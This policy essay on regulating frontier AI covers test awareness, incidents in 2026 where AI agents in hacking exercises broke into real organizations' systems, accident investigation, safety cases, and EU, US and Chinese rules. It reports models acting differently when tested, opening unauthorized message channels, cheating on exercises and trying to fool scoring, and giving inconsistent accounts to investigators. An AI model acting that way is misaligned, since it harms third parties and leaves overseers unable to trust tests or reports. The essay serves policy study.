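Averaging does not help if a model behaves differently whenever somebody is testing it. Car regulators met this problem when Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and reduce their pollution while it lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American regulators exposed the scheme in 2015, only after researchers had measured the exhaust of moving cars. An AI model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

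AI models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would have rated the test one as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance. A small group of people scored 92%. Models have improved greatly since then.

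Recognizing a test changes how a model behaves. Also in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop acting covertly, for example by hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the model recognized that it was being tested.

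Anthropic has since found the opposite effect. It ran its models through simulated exercises resembling its accidents. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. A model might behave better than usual because it has recognized a test, or worse because it has concluded that nobody can get hurt, and a regulator who doesn't know which is happening cannot correct the score.

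Anthropic's tests also did not clearly distinguish two versions of Mythos 5 before release. One had trained on exercises that taught it to accept failure rather than break a rule. The other had not, and it scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out those exercises a mistake and thinks the omission probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. A regulator with the same test results would have had little reason to object to the release.

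### The accidents of 2026

Testing an AI model can itself cause harm, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's hacking tests led to a break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models in those tests ran with fewer safeguards than its products have. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck found an unauthorized way to exchange messages and looked for answers in other organizations' systems. Most already had the answer but kept going because they expected stricter marking than OpenAI was using.

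According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had seen some of the unauthorized messages in late May, but the people who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the messages' importance. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

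Anthropic then reviewed its own records. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. The company found a fourth in August. An outside partner had built all the exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another concluded that it had reached a full replica of the internet, and stopped when it realized its mistake.

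A government tester had an accident too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. So moving dangerous tests from companies to a public agency would not by itself make them safe.

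Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. This shows the difficulty of testing a model without knowing all the ways it can fail, and Anthropic expects that other gaps remain. It says that designing tests that reliably reveal every such failure is an unsolved problem.

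Drug companies need the FDA's clearance before they test a new drug on people. An AI regulator could similarly require somebody to check a sandbox before the first hacking test. Without that check, compulsory testing would create more opportunities for accidents like these.

### Finding out what went wrong

AI investigators can replay an accident and change one detail, an advantage that air-crash investigators lack. In July, Anthropic described accidents involving its models as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later reran Mythos 5 from points in the record with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model usually attacked anyway, and held back only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

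Questioning Mythos 5 did not help much. It gave inconsistent answers and was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its reply. An investigator relying only on its account would probably have repeated Anthropic's first mistake.

Outsiders can do this work only if the company lets them. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, although the agents had begun misbehaving in May. Greenblatt (2026), under the same title, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every exercise, and that they then spent days trying to fool the scoring system. The investigators could not run the model that was mainly responsible because OpenAI had locked it away. To get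 through the records, they relied heavily on another OpenAI model, which had played a small part in the attack.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is more generous. It lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and allows employees to share confidential information. But even with good access, outsiders may be unable to publish what they learn. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a respectable reason, but readers cannot check the conclusions and competitors cannot learn from the evidence.

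The National Transportation Safety Board does not need Boeing's permission to investigate or publish its report. Arnold and Llerena, experts quoted by Common Dreams, say no government agency has "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and hire specialists such as METR. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, urges the government to examine failures across the whole system, with a view to regulation.

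An investigator would also need AI companies to keep the right records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* argues that existing incident reports depend largely on public information, so they omit the agent's reasoning, its browsing history and other data needed to find the cause. Airliners carry flight recorders because governments require them. The Decoder reports that METR, which had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth.

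### The academic debate on approval before release

Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), but only for the riskiest activities and only where other rules seemed inadequate. They thought a licence was too heavy a burden for the models of that year. A government could require one before a company released a model widely, as in other dangerous industries, or before it developed the model at all. They thought a licence for development might be a useful addition, partly because somebody could steal or leak a model before its release. The accidents of 2026 strengthen the case for licensing development, because unreleased models did damage without being stolen.

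Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as a system in which the maker must carry out certain experiments and the government's permission depends on the results. They found that it fits frontier AI badly in four ways:

- The product is hard to define, because a model can be modified and built into many others.
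- Nobody knows the possible harms well enough to assign them probabilities.
- Harm can spread from one user or system to others.
- Many different people and companies help to develop a model and put it to use, so responsibility is divided.

These objections apply to copying the FDA without changes, and Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests and experience with milder rules could overcome some of them. *Certified Safe*, which draws on their paper, is more favourable to approval, but it lists seven steps that a government should take or seriously pursue before applying approval to frontier models. The two works differ more over how soon a government could require approval than over whether it should eventually do so.

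*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that after an incident, a government agency could demand access to a model and its documents, work out the cause, and order every relevant company to fix the same weakness. The agency would not have to predict a model's behaviour, so bad tests would matter less. However, the proposal covers only extreme threats to national security, for which waiting for an incident is most dangerous.

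Much of this disagreement is about whether the company should bear the burden of proof, as with drugs, or the government should, as with cars, when nobody can test a product well. Unreliable tests don't settle whether governments should require approval, because they make a certificate less reliable but also make an uncertified model harder to trust.

Drug trials grow larger with each phase, and an AI regulator could likewise allow a model a limited number of closely monitored users before its general release. The regulator could then learn from real use instead of simulations. This would work for faults that show up often and do limited harm, but not for a model that behaved well until it had millions of users or one that escaped its developer's control before the trial began.

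### Safety cases instead of a pass mark

A regulator could ask AI companies for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Gary Marcus recommended them to the Senate in 2023. Britain made oil companies write them for offshore platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The company states its main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, and the regulator looks for the weakest part of the argument. The argument can differ for each system, so nobody has to agree on a single score that every model must reach.

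Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument for AI in 2024. In Heron's case they would run as follows:

- **Inability:** Heron could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** Heron might be able to, but the sandbox, monitors and other safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** Heron could get past the safeguards, but would not behave that way.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have proved credible judge Heron to be safe.

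A developer can test a model's inability to cause harm fairly directly, but it has to be sure that it has drawn out the model's full abilities. As models improve, the inability argument stops being true and the developer has to rely on control. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show how easily a sandbox can fail, and a company whose model could defeat its safeguards would have to argue that the model is trustworthy. Trustworthiness is the hardest claim to support because most of the evidence comes from tests the model may recognize as tests. Safety cases force a company to say where its argument depends on unreliable tests, but they don't make those tests more reliable.

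Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases, and METR has begun to challenge them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's written report and could not check its evidence for themselves. The embedded evaluators that Amodei has promised should be able to do so. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

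A safety case also has to be an honest attempt to find danger. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before, should have identified the fire hazard. An official review found that its writers had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption.

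## What governments have done, and competition between countries

Governments have acted without waiting for better tests. By December 2026, the European Union was enforcing a law on general-purpose models, California had a disclosure law, and New York's was about to take effect. The US federal government had forced two models off the market, although it had no AI law. Only the European law comes close to what Amodei asked for in June, and none of these governments has adopted the limits on speed or capability that he and Altman asked for in November.

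### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) borrows heavily from EU product-safety law. Under that law, a toymaker has to show that its toys meet safety requirements, usually by following agreed technical standards, before it can put the CE mark on them. Riskier products may also have to be checked by an outside testing organization, called a notified body. The Act applies the same procedures to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants.

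The EU has delayed its high-risk rules. The rules for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring were due in August 2026, but a law that summer moved them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to trouble with the technical standards. Product-safety law relies on such standards to define what a safe product is, and the ones for AI were unfinished.

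The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers have had to follow them since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. Amodei chose the same threshold in June. Under *Article 55*, the developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control among those risks, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

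No official has to approve a model before release. Afterwards, the AI Office can demand documents, examine the model and require changes, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that ignores the request can face the same fine.

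For frontier models, the Act works much like American car regulation, in which the maker checks its own product and the regulator can intervene later. It contains most of Amodei's June plan, except compulsory outside testing and the power to block a model before release. But IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. It might therefore not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

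### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much milder than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which makes SB 53 one of the few laws to cover unreleased models.

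Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework, but it can be fined up to $1 million for breaking a framework it has published. This gives the law more force than the White House accord. The approach is limited, though, because a company can usually rewrite a promise before breaking it. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

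Both laws resemble the requirement that carmakers send reports to NHTSA, but neither comes with safety standards or an agency that can order a recall. Amodei supported both laws as a first step.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

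Developers can also decline. The order states that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy site, adds that Trump could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition is too narrow or if the review is too short. The definition is narrow, since it would not cover a model that was good at designing pathogens but bad at hacking.

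Unlike the regimes for cars, aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants, the order lets companies choose whether to take part. Amodei still welcomed it as an incremental step towards a larger role for government. Within days, the government took a large role in his own company's affairs.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organizations, according to the German broadcaster DW. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent it a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

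The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives Sacks's account, in which a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

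Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow trick that had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick. Anthropic doubted that any company could build model safeguards that can't be evaded, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

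The public could not tell who was right, because the letter gave no details of the threat and the government had published no standard to test Fable against. Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 is the easiest to check. If it is correct, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability away from attackers.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Export controls normally stop companies from sending goods or technical knowledge abroad, and Rozenshtein writes that the government had never before enforced them to control access to an AI model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from all countries. Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights, and regulators had treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. In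 January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

A legal technology company sued on 23 June. A week later, the Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and both models were available again on 1 July. Just Security points out that the settlement covered only those two models, so the government could restrict another model in the same way.

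### Licensing without a licensing law

OpenAI had meant to release GPT-5.6 to everybody on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October. He works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that also published his longer argument, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. A company that has watched the government shut down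 a competitor's product will not feel free to refuse a request.

Conner is largely right, at least about releases. The government withdrew permission from Anthropic, and OpenAI waited to get it. The system still lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable for companies, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. In October the administration had not published its framework for early access. Conner could not say which models it covered, or whether a company could also share a model with a foreign government. The question of sharing matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

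Conner worries that the administration could show favouritism by secretly giving the Republican Party, but not the Democrats, early access to a powerful model before an election, or by holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's. He openly opposes the president and presents these as possibilities. But the Defense Department was already in court with Anthropic over an attempt to blacklist the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Even if officials acted only out of concern for security, they could not easily prove it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release.

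The health secretary can suspend a drug's approval just as fast, so speed was not the problem. But the drug's maker gets a hearing afterwards, and the FAA must certify an aircraft that meets the standards, whatever the White House thinks of its manufacturer. Amodei had asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" days before the letter arrived.

The events of June support one argument against regulation. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power", and it preferred the voluntary testing that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted since 2024. But the lack of a licensing law didn't prevent the abuse, because officials found a choke point in a law written for something else. A statute with published criteria and a right to go to court would have constrained them more.

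| Measure | What the company must do | When | Who can stop the model | Nearest existing regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | Without prior approval | The Commission, by a request backed by fines | Cars |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Show that the system meets the requirements, usually by its own assessment | Before sale, mostly from December 2027 | National authorities or the AI Office | Cars; closer to aircraft where an outside body must check |
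| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report on models and incidents | At release and after incidents | Nobody | Carmakers' reports to NHTSA, without recalls |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, though it may offer early access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Nobody, under the order itself | None |
| Commerce letter of 12 June | Obtain a licence before giving foreigners access | Three days after release | The Commerce Department | Nuclear licensing, without published criteria |

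### Bills before Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and those that released a system without doing so would face fines of at least $1 million a day. They would not necessarily have to pass the tests, so the bill falls short of type certification.

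The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations before certain systems go into use, mainly to prevent discrimination. A draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models. Conner describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the problems exposed in June. He would let a president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the decision and courts could review it.

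The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Even nuclear law is milder, since a qualified applicant can get a licence for a reactor. The ban's scope would depend on the list of precursors, and the libertarian magazine Reason warned in a headline that the bill would criminalize today's AI. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Amodei's speed limit has a similar purpose, but it would make companies wait rather than forbid the work.

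Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, and Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, according to Parekh. They will still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate.

The hardest issue to negotiate may be how much power states keep to regulate AI. Trump signed an order in December 2025 to curtail state AI laws, and much of the industry wants a single set of national rules. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. A weak federal law that overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

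### What Americans tell pollsters

In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This is better evidence than a question about whether AI should be safe, because respondents had to weigh safety against speed. But the question combined safety with data security, so many people may have been thinking about their personal data rather than extinction, and it did not mention China.

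The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe with people who want a permanent ban, and Congress could not satisfy both groups with the same law. Both polls were taken before the accidents of 2026.

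### If China does not slow down

Many opponents of strict rules accept that AI is dangerous but think it would be more dangerous for China to build the most powerful systems first. Their argument has four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a large military and economic advantage.
2. American rules would slow American companies more than Chinese ones.
3. They would slow them enough to cost the United States its lead.
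4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

The first premise is plausible for AI that people can control. But a country that loses control of its own superintelligence wins nothing, so the argument is weakest against rules meant to prevent that loss of control.

The second claim is partly right. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House framework leaves out open models and cannot bind Chinese laboratories. But Chinese companies also learn from American models. Anthropic has accused several, including DeepSeek, of distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. If an American company delays a model's release, companies that want to distill it have to wait too.

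The third premise depends on the size of America's lead over China. The research group Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A 30-day government review before release would use up little of that lead, especially since research would continue during the review. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait under Amodei's speed limit would delay superintelligence by about four months. If Chinese companies continued at full speed, a seven-month lead would shrink to three months, and a four-month lead would disappear.

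Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", which is longer than the average lead. His plan can provide that much time only if China also slows down or the lead grows. He supports chip export controls partly to increase the lead, though smuggling weakens the controls. Competition with China is therefore a poor reason to reject disclosure, accident investigation or short tests, but it does give strong reason to doubt that the United States can slow down for years on its own.

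Whether the fourth premise is true depends on how likely people think extinction is, and the leaders' estimates do not settle that.

Badly designed rules can drive away companies' customers as well as delay their work. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A foreign bank that lost access to Fable overnight would have good reason to run a Chinese open model on its own computers, where the US government cannot switch it off. Rozenshtein adds that excluding foreign employees could drive away researchers the American companies need, including some who might have fixed the fault. Clear rules, announced in advance, would do less damage.

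### China's own rules

China already checks some AI before release. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence opinion have had to do a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers to be acceptable. As written, these rules are closer to premarket approval than any that American companies face at home.

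But the rules are largely about what a chatbot says, including whether it undermines the state. A 90% pass mark might be enough for that, but it would be far too low for a model that could explain how to make a pathogen. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they would do little to stop a company losing control of a model inside its laboratory. They show that China does not leave its AI companies alone, but they do not show that it would accept limits on how capable AI models can be.

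The United States and China can cooperate on narrow points. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A hotline for AI incidents requires less trust than a treaty, because neither side has to admit inspectors. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank during a test, a quick call could keep Chinese officials from mistaking the accident for an attack. But a hotline works only if the other side answers, and when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

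### Common standards for aircraft

Aviation shows how countries that distrust one another can share safety rules. In December 1944, 52 governments signed a convention in Chicago that led to the International Civil Aviation Organization, now a United Nations agency. The agency sets minimum standards, but each country certifies its own aircraft. Other members must recognize those certificates if the rules used to issue them meet those standards.

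The Soviet Union stayed out until 1970, so the system worked for a quarter of a century without America's main rival. Countries had a strong incentive to join because their airlines wanted to land in other countries. The United States still uses that incentive. If the FAA finds that a country's aviation authority does not meet international standards, that country's airlines cannot add new routes to America.

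National aviation regulators also kept the power to make their own decisions. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, two days before the FAA did. A common standard for AI could likewise let Europe or China reject a model that the United States had approved.

Countries could enforce AI rules by controlling access to their markets, as they enforced aviation rules by controlling access to their airports. A Chinese developer that wants to sell a frontier model in Europe already has to comply with the AI Act, and Amodei intends his November principles for other countries' laws as well as America's. But unlike an airline flying abroad, a laboratory can train a dangerous model and use it internally without another country's permission. Open models can also cross borders without being sold. The aviation precedent is therefore promising for AI products that companies sell abroad. For secret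 or unreleased systems, governments would need something closer to nuclear inspections, and both China and the United States would have to let inspectors in.
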